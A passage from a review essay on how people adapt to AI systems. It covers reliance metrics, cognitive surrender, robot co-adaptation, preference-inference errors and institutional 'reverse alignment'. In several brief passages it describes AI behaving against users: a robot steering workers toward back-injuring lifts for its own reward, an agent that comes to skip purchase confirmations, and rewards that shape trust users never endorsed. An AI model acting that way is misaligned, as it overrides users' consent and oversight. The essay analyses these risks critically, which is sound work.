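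The participants' written comments suggest why the explanations helped so little. An explanation was useful when it contained a rule that also covered the new question, but it could mislead when it included a plausible detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. One participant, for example, inferred from a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous.

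Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people spot errors. The participants were high school graduates who knew some science but probably could not solve the hard entrance-exam problems in the study. Each participant judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups of 25 saw different material alongside the answers. The shares of wrong answers accepted, given below, are calculated from the precision and recall reported in the paper.

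| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's full reasoning persuades people without informing them, but in their results it raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only two. Their conclusion fits one-sided arguments somewhat better, because those raised acceptance of wrong answers by five points. Arguments for and against lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about six points. Each group made fewer than 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of five or six points amount to a handful of judgements.

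Length alone can also raise confidence. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

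The wording of the uncertainty made more difference. People's calibration and discrimination both improved when the researchers kept only the cases in which the stated certainty matched the model's internal probability. However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They could better judge when the model was likely to be wrong, but still did not know the right answer.

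## Judging what an AI system produces

A person who can predict a system's answer must still judge whether it is right. They compare it with the evidence and their own view, then accept, correct or reject it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) report that people often fall short of calibrated reliance, relying on the system too much or too little.

The phrase "aligning humans to AI" is an awkward fit for judging an AI system's output, because someone who gets better at catching the system's errors will disagree with it more often when it is wrong.

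### Two measures of reliance

How often people follow advice says little about how well they judge it, because they may already have reached the same answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer each question twice, before and after seeing the advice. They count only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, and they calculate two scores:

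relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switches to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases in which the person keeps their right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and calibrated reliance means scoring high on both.

Suppose a person and an AI system answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 40, and both give the same wrong answer on 10. Only the AI is right on 30, and only the person is right on 20. The person therefore gets 60 right and the AI gets 70. If the person keeps every answer the AI confirms, their final score depends on how they handle the 50 disagreements.

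| What the person does when they disagree | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct answers | Final agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 | 1 | 60 | 50% |
| Always switches | 1 | 0 | 70 | 100% |
| Switches in 24 of the 30, holds firm in 8 of the 20 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 72 | 86% |
| Switches in 24 of the 30, holds firm in 16 of the 20 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80 | 78% |
| Switches in all 30, holds firm in all 20 | 1 | 1 | 90 | 80% |

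Holding firm in 16 cases instead of 8 adds eight correct answers and lowers agreement by eight points. Even someone who handled every disagreement perfectly would agree with the AI 80 percent of the time, less than the person who got 72 right. Someone who switched in 20 of the 30 cases and held firm in 10 of the 20 would also reach 80 percent agreement, but with only 70 correct answers.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases of initial agreement because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. This makes sense for measuring reliance, but judging an output also involves catching errors that the person and the AI share. In the example, a person with perfect scores still gets 10 questions wrong because the AI gives the same wrong answers. To find those errors, they would need other evidence, such as a source document or a test of the answer.

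A low score for self-reliance can also be the best a person can do. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no pattern to learn. If the person in the example could not tell the 30 cases from the 20, they should always switch to the AI's answer, because the AI is right in most of the disagreements. The person who got 72 right did only slightly better than always switching would have, but would still meet Schemmer and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance, which requires the person with AI advice to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone.

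Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 200 people, who sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. The reviews were chosen so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict switched to its right answers 30 percent of the time and kept their own right answers 72 percent of the time. When the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it, the figures were 39 and 69 percent. The increase in switching was barely statistically significant, and the other difference was not significant. Average trust in the AI was almost the same in both groups, so the highlighting seems to have changed what people did without changing how much they trusted the AI. Neither group did significantly better with the AI than alone.

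The two scores can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations based only on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. An overall accuracy score would have combined the gain and the loss.

Asking people for their own answer first may itself affect how carefully they judge the AI's advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which making people commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's reduced over-reliance more reliably than giving them explanations. People in two-step experiments may therefore be more careful than people using a chatbot at work. But in a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would be violent, three interventions meant to force participants to think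 failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice.

### Trust as a form of critical thinking

Shen and colleagues place trust and reliance under "Critical Thinking around AI", together with selective adoption of AI tools, ethical concerns and audits. They call for "appropriate reliance and skepticism", so they do not treat more trust as always better. But putting trust in this category makes it easy to mistake more trust for better critical thinking. A designer whose interface raised users' trust could count this as progress even if the users had stopped checking the outputs.

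Trust in an AI system and scrutiny of it do not always go together. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more willingness to rely on an AI system followed its advice more often (correlation 0.43). Participants who used the underlying evidence tended to report less willingness to rely on the system, while those who used its explanations tended to report more, though both relationships were fairly weak. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

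*The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues. Workers with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. Distrust may lead people to check, as it did for the participant quoted above, or checking may give them reasons for distrust, and neither study establishes which comes first.

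Distrusting an AI system can also be poor judgement. The person in the 100-case example who never switches accepts none of the AI's errors but gets the fewest answers right.

How well people catch errors in an AI's answer also depends on what they check it against. Participants in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) looked for errors in AI-generated answers using one of three aids: the full source document, passages retrieved from it, or an AI-written explanation of whether the source supported the answer. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document and did about as well. They were also fast with the AI-written explanations, but they relied on the AI too much and were less accurate than with the source.

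### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, such as by using a calculator while working through a budget.

Their three experiments used seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, chosen at random, with a short justification each time.

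In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot, which they did on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed 93 percent of its correct answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 46 percent of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71 percent when its answer was correct and 32 percent when it was wrong. These last two figures include puzzles on which they didn't consult it. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

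An agreement score would make these participants look well aligned with the chatbot. They rarely departed from its answers, and their accuracy rose and fell with the chatbot's.

The 80 percent figure, however, is only an indirect measure of surrender. The experimenters recorded what people answered, so someone who read the justification carefully and found it convincing counts the same as someone who copied the answer. Many participants might also have reached the tempting answer on their own, since people working alone failed more than half of the puzzles. Nobody can calculate participants' relative self-reliance without a first answer from each of them. The fall from 46 to 32 percent is better evidence, because it shows that wrong advice led people to fail puzzles they would otherwise have solved.

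Across correct and wrong advice combined, people with the chatbot solved about 51 percent of the puzzles, slightly more than people working alone. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy. But average confidence rose from 65 to 77 percent, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 20 points to about 26. Confidence also did not fall significantly among people who happened to receive more wrong answers.

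People can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this option in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for people who could ask for AI advice. In another, access to the advice cut correct answers from 28 to 10 percent and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

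Even when the advice appeared without people asking for it, the share of declined answers fell from 35 percent to 1 percent.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong. But a participant who had found chatbots reliable about films could reasonably have expected a good answer, and several newer models often answered most of the questions correctly. The problem may therefore have been partly the participants' mental model of the AI. Even so, the experiments show a kind of bad judgment that the two reliance scores miss. A person who has no answer of their own and receives a wrong one may do best to leave the question open.

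### Paying people to be right

Shaw and Nave tested a remedy in their third experiment, with 450 participants. One group received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The other group received no such rewards or feedback.

| | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed, when consulted | 88% | 92% |
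| Wrong advice rejected, when consulted | 20% | 42% |
| Puzzles solved when the AI was correct | 69% | 81% |
| Puzzles solved when the AI was wrong | 31% | 46% |
| Puzzles solved without AI | 42% | 64% |

The treatment made people slightly more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was correct and much less likely to agree when it was wrong, as calibrated reliance requires. A general warning to distrust AI might have reduced agreement with correct answers as well as wrong ones.

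The remedy was only partly effective, since people in the treated group still followed most of the wrong advice they received. They also solved far more puzzles without AI than the untreated group did, so much of the improvement may have come from working harder on the puzzles. Working harder is also part of judging the chatbot, because the surest way to find out that its answer is wrong is often to solve the puzzle. Shaw and Nave gave the money and the feedback together, so the results do not show how much each contributed. Marcoccia and colleagues tested money without describing any such feedback, and it helped less. In one of their experiments, people with AI advice declined to answer 2 percent of the time, which rose to 8 percent when right answers were rewarded and wrong ones penalized. Under the same rewards and penalties, people without AI declined 41 percent of the time.

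Feedback also requires someone who knows the right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, which rules out a reliance score. Someone whose chatbot advises moving closer to an ailing parent can still check its factual claims and ask whether its reasons reflect what they care about. But earlier research cited in the paper found that people may examine an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

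### Which side an audit aligns

An audit applies the same kind of judgement to a whole system, as when an auditor finds that a hiring tool ranks applicants lower if they have taken parental leave. Shen and colleagues put audits of deployed systems on the human side of their framework, but human evaluation of whether AI matches people's values on the AI side. In their proposals for future research on both sides, they also call for people to be able to detect and stop harmful AI behaviour.

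There is a good case for counting this work as part of the human side, because training auditors or teaching users to check sources changes people. Even a well-built system may still do harm if nobody examines its outputs. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, argue that alignment requires designing the person and the AI together, and that constraining the AI alone cannot achieve it. In the 100-case example, the number of correct answers rises from 72 to 80 when the person holds firm more often, although the AI has not changed. If alignment means that the combined result serves people's ends, better human judgement improves it directly.

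Gutoreva and colleagues suggest that researchers could measure how closely a person and an AI are coupled by calculating the mutual information between their decisions, which is how much one party's decisions reveal about the other's. This would not measure how well the person judges, because a person who copied every answer would score very high.

The case for the AI side is that the auditor's skill is a means of aligning AI to humans, much as a building inspector's training is a means of making buildings safe. The auditor compares the hiring tool with the law and the employer's aims. If they conflict, the tool is at fault and the developer should change it. An auditor who came to accept the tool's treatment of parental leave would have failed at the job, even though the auditor's judgments would then match the tool's.

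The second case is stronger when the audit leads to a repair. But a user who rejects one bad answer usually does not change the system, which may give the next user the same answer. The gain then comes entirely from how the person works, so it is reasonable to call it a change on the human side. Saying that the person has been aligned "to" the AI is still misleading, because both the auditor and the user judge the system by a standard that did not come from it.

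That standard is harder to keep independent when AI helps with the checking. Ru distinguishes between carrying out a step and governing the work, which includes setting the goal, choosing the criteria and making the final judgement. An auditor could have an AI system read 10,000 job applications and still govern the audit. But an auditor who personally read every application using criteria suggested by the hiring tool being audited would learn little more than whether the tool follows its own rules.

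## Changing how people work with AI systems

People also change what they do when they work with an AI system, such as by rewording prompts, rearranging routines and handing over tasks they used to do themselves. The usual standard for these changes is joint performance, or how well the person and the system together achieve a goal the person already has. For example, someone who wants to get a table out of a room loses nothing by turning it the other way if that makes it easier to get through the door.

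### A robot that leads or gives way

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, studied this situation with a robot called HERB. A person and HERB can carry the table out with HERB facing the door or facing away from it. The researchers assume that facing the door is better because it gives HERB's forward sensor a better view of the doorway. A newcomer who doesn't know about the sensor may prefer HERB to face away. The pair may settle for this worse arrangement if HERB always follows the person, but the person may stop trusting HERB if it always insists on facing the door.

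Their robot therefore estimates how adaptable its partner is. In the model, a person follows one strategy, sees the robot following another, and switches to the robot's strategy with probability α. Someone with an α of 0 never switches, and someone with an α of 1 switches at the first opportunity. The robot starts by turning the table its own way and updates its estimate of α after each response. At every step it chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, so it keeps leading people who seem likely to follow and gives way to the rest.

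As a simplified example, suppose the robot starts with equal weight on five values of α: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Its estimated probability that the person will switch is then 0.5. If the person refuses, the robot multiplies each weight by 1 − α, the chance of a refusal, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The estimate falls to 0.25 after one refusal and to about 0.17 after two. The full model uses the same five values but assumes that people respond to the last three steps, not only the latest one.

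In the experiment, 69 people worked with a simulated HERB online, clicking buttons to rotate the table. If they and the robot chose opposite directions, the table didn't move. The researchers set the starting position so that the worse arrangement looked closer, and kept only participants who said they preferred it. Among people who worked with the adaptive robot, 57 percent ended up using its strategy, compared with 26 percent of those whose robot had learned their preference by swapping roles with them. A third robot never gave way, so everyone who worked with it had to switch to finish the task. People rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the third, though the difference was barely significant, and they were not significantly more satisfied.

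This is a success by the standard of joint performance if the robot's strategy is better. Participants had little way of knowing whether it was, because HERB could steer them only by turning the table. Some guessed that it wanted to face the door, while others thought it couldn't move backwards. A person can therefore change their behavior usefully without improving their mental model.

A second task shows why it matters where the standard comes from. A person and HERB had to pass each other in a hallway. The researchers asked each of 65 participants which side they preferred, then made that side the robot's goal to guarantee a conflict. The "optimal" outcome was therefore whichever one the participant had not chosen. Still, 48 percent of participants gave way, not far below the share in the table task. This makes giving way poor evidence that people have recognised a better strategy.

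*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), which describes the same model of adaptability, states that a robot guiding people should maximise "its own reward function, which is different than the human's". This can help the person when the two functions differ only because the robot has better information about how to reach a shared goal. But a warehouse robot could use the same method to raise its reward by steering workers towards a way of lifting that moves more boxes and hurts their backs.

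Participants also learned about the robot. In another experiment, 58 people did the table task and then the hallway task. Of those who had refused to adapt to HERB the first time, 79 percent refused again. One explained that HERB had eventually adapted before, "so I stood my ground". These people had formed an accurate mental model of HERB and used it to get their own way. Greater trust didn't make people more compliant either. When 43 people repeated the table task, those who had held out trusted HERB more afterwards, but only 13 percent switched to its strategy in the second round.

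### Better prompts and habits of delegation

Changes in people's behavior are easier to test cleanly in prompting, because researchers can separate the person's contribution from the system's. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture using an image generator. Each person wrote at least ten prompts, with a bonus for the closest matches. Some used DALL-E 2 and others used its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had.

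People with DALL-E 3 produced closer matches. To find out why, the researchers also ran the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, and divided the improvement into two parts:

total gain = (old prompts on new model − old prompts on old model) + (new prompts on new model − old prompts on new model)

The model accounted for 51 percent of the gain and the changed prompts for 49 percent. People of all skill levels adapted, mostly by trial and error. For a third group using DALL-E 3, another model, GPT-4, rewrote the prompts without participants' knowledge, which erased 58 percent of the improvement. The experiment took place in December 2023, so the shares may well differ for current systems. An advantage of the design over much research on adaptation is that the target picture stayed on the screen, so participants could change how they worked without changing what counted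 as success.

Delegation is harder to assess this way because people don't always choose what to delegate based on the task. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) compared 73 people who managed a website through ordinary menus, an AI assistant or both. Using the assistant reduced clicking, scrolling and moving between pages. The type of operation, such as creating or deleting a record, was not significantly related to whether people delegated it, although a mistaken deletion can do much more harm than a mistaken search. Differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation in use of the assistant.

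A person and an AI system would normally perform best together if the person delegated some operations and kept others. The study is too small to show that people ignore risk, but it suggests that much delegation is a personal habit. So a manager who sees an employee delegating more each month can't conclude that the employee has found a better division of labour.

### Training both partners at once

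*Co-Alignment* proposes Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment (BiCA), a method for making both partners adapt. It is the most literal attempt to turn two-way alignment into an algorithm. The partners have to guide a traveller across a grid of 64 squares, some of them blocked. The AI moves the traveller but sees only the nine squares around it, while the human partner sees the whole map. They exchange short messages from fixed vocabularies, such as compass directions and numbers.

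Each partner has a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to its possible actions. The AI's policy is a neural network that takes in what the AI can see, the human's latest message and a memory of earlier steps, and chooses whether to go forward, turn left, turn right or stay. The "human" policy is also a neural network, which takes in the map, the AI's message and occasional hints from an instructor, and chooses what to do and what message to send. The researchers made the simulated human somewhat more lifelike by garbling 5 percent of its messages and letting it revise its messaging conventions only some of the time.

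Both policies receive the same reward: 50 points for reaching the goal, minus 1 for each step, 5 for each collision and a small charge for each word sent. Training adjusts them together to reduce a single loss:

loss = task loss + λ<sub>A</sub> × max(0, AI drift − AI limit) + λ<sub>H</sub> × max(0, human drift − human limit) + three further terms

The task loss falls as the partners earn more reward. Drift measures how much a policy's probabilities have changed from its starting version, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The other terms favour simple messages, similar internal representations and few hints from the instructor.

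Suppose the simulated human starts out sending "north" and "east" equally often in some situation. If it moves to a 60–40 split, its drift is 0.02, and if it moves to 90–10, its drift is 0.37. With a limit of 0.1, the first change adds nothing to the loss, and the second adds 0.27 times λ<sub>H</sub>. Each weight, λ<sub>A</sub> or λ<sub>H</sub>, increases while its policy is over the limit and decreases while it is under. A policy can therefore exceed its limit for a while, but the penalty for the same excess keeps growing.

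Because the limits are separate, the designer decides who does the adapting. Setting the human limit near zero gives something close to ordinary one-way alignment, while setting the AI limit near zero puts nearly all the adaptation on the human. The success rate does not show which side adapted.

BiCA succeeded in 85.5 percent of trials and took about 54 steps, compared with 70.3 percent and 60 steps for the baseline in which only the AI adapted. But that baseline also lacked BiCA's instructor, its component for learning a messaging code, and its component for translating between the partners' representations. The 15-point gap is therefore the combined effect of several changes, only one of which is adaptation by the human partner. The paper also reports 15 variants of BiCA with different settings, but these succeeded in only 3 to 16 percent of trials. Because they did so much worse than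 even the baseline, they are little help in working out what produced the gain.

A more basic limit is that training moves the simulated human in whatever direction earns more reward. It can't refuse to adapt, as nearly half of the people who worked with the adaptive HERB did. The result shows that two networks can coordinate better under this scheme, not that people adapt this way. BiCA also tests changes in behavior rather than values, since the simulated human can learn new ways to describe a route but its reward for arriving stays the same throughout.

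Research on joint work generally does not count goals among the things that adapt. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* uses "co-adaptation" for cases in which partners working together adjust their behavior, their mental models or both at the same time. Unlike an older definition of team adaptation that the paper cites, this one does not require a good outcome for the team, so two partners could co-adapt into a worse routine.

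### When an accommodation looks like a preference

Researchers set the goals for HERB, the image generators and BiCA, but personal assistants usually have to work out what their users want. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes explicit preferences, which users state, from implicit ones, which the system infers from patterns in their behaviour. Users also adapt their behaviour to the system's limits, and the system can mistakenly record those adaptations as preferences.

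*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) analyses a general form of this error, in which a robot is wrong about which options a person had. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because the flashy packaging caught their eye, without noticing a cheaper and larger pack nearby. A robot that wrongly assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

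Systems of this kind typically assume that people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(choice | preference, options) = exp(β × value of the choice) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

Here β is how reliably the person picks the best option. The formula applies to Long and Chilton's employee, who let a travel program charge a personal card while the company account was unavailable. Suppose the program starts with a 50 percent probability that the employee prefers the card to the company account, gives the preferred method a value of 2 and the other a value of 1, and sets β to 1. If the program accounts for the card being the only option, the probability stays at 50 percent after the employee approves the charge. If it wrongly treats both methods as available, the probability rises to 73 percent after one trip and 95 percent after three, even though the employee approved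 the card only because the company account was unavailable.

Freedman and colleagues simulated several kinds of these errors in small grid worlds. The typical error didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter, but in the worst case, a robot took the person's choice as strong evidence for the opposite of what they wanted.

The airport case involves a different mistake, which starts with the program's record of the traveller. The traveller who accepted a more distant airport to save $100 expressed a real preference, but perhaps only for that trip. Long and Chilton point out that if the program saves the trade-off and the traveller keeps accepting it, it can become a default even after a short journey to the airport has become more important. Each acceptance then counts as further evidence for the default, although the traveller may have accepted only because changing it would take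 effort. Agreement between traveller and program rises with every booking, even if the traveller's values haven't changed and they still want the nearer airport.

One remedy, suggested by Long and Chilton, is for the program to ask whether to keep the $100 rule for future trips. Another is to store more than the preference itself. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, note that existing memory systems can't distinguish an instruction for one occasion from a standing preference. They trained a language model to record each belief about a user along with its evidence, its scope and whether it is still active. An order for oat milk can then apply to one delivery only. Their method did better than other memory systems on two benchmarks.

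Even a carefully labelled record can be wrong if the history is incomplete. If the log shows that the employee approved the card but not that the company account was down, the record will cite good evidence for a false belief.

Benchmarks may also reward the wrong behaviour. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with long-term memory, criticises tests of stored preferences for treating closer adherence as always better. It describes how, over many interactions, an agent can come to treat a user's liking for fast checkout as permission to skip confirming a purchase. The survey finds no benchmark that gives credit for correctly declining to apply a preference the agent once held. That is somewhat too sweeping, since one benchmark Lu and colleagues used includes changed preferences and requests to forget. But such requests come from users who have already noticed what they want forgotten,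 which the employee with the personal card may not have done.

### People who behave for the algorithm

Some people change their behaviour because they know that a system learns from them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 people a music player and told them different things about how it learned their tastes. Those told that it learned mainly from "likes" and "dislikes" used the buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it learned mainly from listening time. Nearly half of the participants reported using similar tactics in daily life. Some ignored things they enjoyed so that a service wouldn't recommend too much of the same.

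Such a listener has changed their behaviour to suit the algorithm without changing their tastes, and may get better recommendations as a result. But a system that treats this behaviour as a direct sign of taste will classify a song they love as one they dislike. If the company then changes the algorithm, the old data will misrepresent the listener, because they were responding to the previous version.

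Designers can also teach people to behave in ways an algorithm can interpret. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a delivery game. Participants first learned how the game awarded points, then said which of two short routes they preferred. An algorithm that learns from such answers has to assume how people compare routes, which might be by the points collected along each one or by how far each falls short of the best possible decisions. The researchers trained some participants to use the first rule and others the second.

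Both kinds of training made people's answers fit the intended rule better. This is literally human-to-AI alignment, but its purpose is to help the AI learn what people want, and the researchers stress that they are not trying to change the underlying goal. Training in the second rule did help the algorithm learn goals that led to good play, but training in the first led to comparatively poor results, which suggests that people can conform to an algorithm's assumptions without the algorithm learning what they want any better.

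The delivery game also had a known scoring system, which the researchers had taught the participants. Most of what people want from AI has no such system. If a designer trained people to express preferences about medical advice, for example, it would be hard to show that the training had changed their answers without changing their preferences.

### Preferences that form during the work

In the cases so far, the system misread a preference the person already had. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* that preferences also emerge through interaction. They describe a developer who at first accepts an AI assistant's code to work quickly. After some errors, the developer wants explanations and checks the code more carefully. As the assistant proves reliable again, the developer checks less. A system trained on isolated comparisons would learn whatever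 the developer preferred at the time.

Chen and colleagues propose training AI on whole interactions instead. The objective is to maximise the expected total, over every step, of

r(situation, person's action, AI's action; everything that has happened so far)

where r is a reward for what the two achieve jointly. They call a step complementary when the reward for both acting is greater than the reward for either acting alone. An assistant that asks a tedious question could then score well if the answer prevents a bug later, even though the developer would have preferred uninterrupted code at that moment. The proposal is a research agenda that grew out of a 2025 workshop with 70 participants, and it has yet to face a test with real developers.

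The developer in this example changed only their preferences about means. They wanted working code throughout, but revised how much to check as they learned how reliable the assistant was. Chen and colleagues judge the outcome by whether the code is correct and maintainable and whether people keep appropriate oversight, and this standard stays the same when the developer's habits change.

But preferences that emerge through interaction can also be about goals. A developer may begin by wanting to understand every part of a program and, after a year of approving code they haven't read, no longer mind not understanding it. Because the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, a designer could tie it to whatever the developer currently approves of. The reward would then rise as the developer lost interest in understanding the code. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the related danger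 that a system rewarded for results may shape people's trust and reliance in ways they never endorsed.

### Tools that learn from their users

A fair objection is that people have to adapt to every tool. Typists learn a keyboard layout and drivers learn how hard to press the brake, and few people worry that this changes their preferences. On this view, learning to write prompts is one more skill, and treating it as a threat to human values is an overreaction.

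The objection holds for many uses of AI. In Jahani and colleagues' experiment, learning to use the image generator was much like learning to use a brake. The generator kept no memory of earlier prompts, so it had no record of participants' preferences that their actions could change.

Most tools, however, do not learn from the adaptation. A keyboard doesn't use a typist's habits to infer what the typist would like to write. An assistant that stores preferences may do something close to that, and its next suggestion will depend on what it stored. Makers of ordinary products learn from behaviour too, as when a shop takes strong sales of the only size it stocks as a sign of demand, but the shop's customers still know what size they wanted and can go elsewhere. The assistant applies what it infers to one person, often within days and without showing them the inference.

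Developers can test for this difference. When the company account is working again, the travel program could show the employee both ways to pay, with neither selected in advance. If the employee goes back to the company account, the card was an accommodation and the program should delete the saved preference. If they keep choosing the card, they may prefer it or may have become used to it.

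## Changing institutions instead of persons

The company whose employee kept paying for work trips with a personal card could also forbid staff to pay for travel themselves. This rule would solve the problem without changing the employee's preferences or the travel program. Shen and colleagues count such changes to laws, schools, workplaces and public attitudes as part of the human-to-AI direction.

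### What the framework groups together

The 2024 review lists education, the workplace, misinformation and social norms under AI's impacts on society. It lists regulation, shifts in public acceptance, checklists for responsible AI, and "Surveillance and Intervention" (here, people monitoring algorithms) under society's reactions to AI. These topics differ considerably in who adjusts to whom.

| What changes | Example | Who adjusts |
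|---|---|---|
| Regulation and oversight | A law requires a person to review automated loan refusals | Companies change their AI to suit the public |
| Workplaces and education | A hospital reorganises its wards around a scheduling program | Depends on what the redesign is for |
| Public acceptance | Shoppers stop objecting to face recognition in stores | The public changes to suit the AI |

Regulation and rising acceptance can end the same conflict, the first by changing how AI is used and the second by changing people's attitudes toward it. If residents object to face recognition in stores, the city council can ban it or the residents can get used to it. As with an audit, people have to learn about AI to get a ban passed, but the ban's purpose is to make the use of AI conform to the residents' objection.

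*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes more clearly between "capability-modifying" measures, which affect how developers build AI capabilities and make them available, and adaptation, which reduces the harm from AI while taking its capabilities and their spread as given. A licensing rule for developers is a capability-modifying measure, while a bank adapts when it stops accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity because AI can now imitate voices. The paper argues that adaptation becomes more necessary as AI gets cheaper to develop, because controlling capabilities becomes harder.

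The bank has adjusted to AI without approving of it. It still wants to keep thieves out of its customers' accounts, and has changed its procedure because the old one no longer works. Adapting to AI is therefore different from accepting it, although "society adjusting to AI" could describe either.

### Recalibrating acceptance

Shen and colleagues introduce society's reactions to AI as including "efforts to regulate AI deployment, re-calibrate societal acceptance, and manage potential backlash".

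On a charitable reading, recalibrating acceptance means correcting it, whether up or down. Shen and colleagues use the same word for trust, where they ask for both skepticism and reliance. On that reading, a public that trusts an unreliable medical chatbot should accept it less. Shen and colleagues' entry on acceptance also describes "investigating" attitudes over time, which a pollster can do without trying to change them.

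The wording can also be read more critically. "Efforts" to recalibrate acceptance go beyond studying it, and managing backlash suggests that public objections are a problem to handle. Shen and colleagues do not say who would make these efforts or what standard acceptance should match. A system's performance can't be the only standard, because some people object to face recognition precisely when it works well.

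Suppose a city uses a program that wrongly flags 5 in every 100 benefit claims as fraudulent, and 40 percent of residents accept its use. The city could reduce the errors to 1 in 100, or leave the program unchanged and pay for an advertising campaign. If acceptance rises to 60 percent either way, an opinion survey will not show whether the city improved the program or only advertised it. The review lists public opinion surveys as one of two methods for evaluating AI's effects on society. The other, analysis of large-scale behavioural data, has the same weakness if it only counts how many people use a system.

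Humana (2026), in *Human Flourishing and Dignity*, warns that asking how people will stay relevant can make technology "appear fixed and human life the variable that must accommodate it". This criticism only partly applies to Shen and colleagues, who want the future development of AI to be guided by research on how society adapts. But if researchers find that people have come to accept a system, developers could respond by building more systems like it.

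### The "reverse alignment" proposal

Weyl, Evans and White propose a more ambitious plan for institutions in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, published in the magazine *Noema* in July 2026 with the support of a 23-member coalition. They call for "reverse alignment", the redesign of institutions, norms, skills and governance so that societies can use AI safely and share its benefits. They argue that researchers have detailed plans for making AI more capable and aligning it with human values, but little more than vague suggestions for preparing society for it.

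They expect three kinds of failure if institutions stay as they are. Companies may reorganise work faster than workers can retrain, bargain or move, so that higher productivity doesn't make most people better off. AI may produce text, images and code faster than people can check them. And governments may use AI to monitor people cheaply while rights of appeal lag behind.

RadicalxChange's *On Reverse Alignment*, an account of an August 2026 discussion hosted by a nonprofit that Weyl founded, explains the name. Alignment makes machines consistent with human values, and reverse alignment is the "inverse move" of changing institutions so that machines can be useful and harmless at scale. The reasoning is that a well-aligned system can still do damage in an unprepared society. For example, an AI legal assistant that did exactly what its users asked might satisfy each of them but overwhelm the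 courts by helping thousands of people file plausible but weak lawsuits.

The proposal covers twelve areas:

- identity checks, privacy and the origin of media
- payment for training data and cooperation between AI agents
- shared public understanding and democracy
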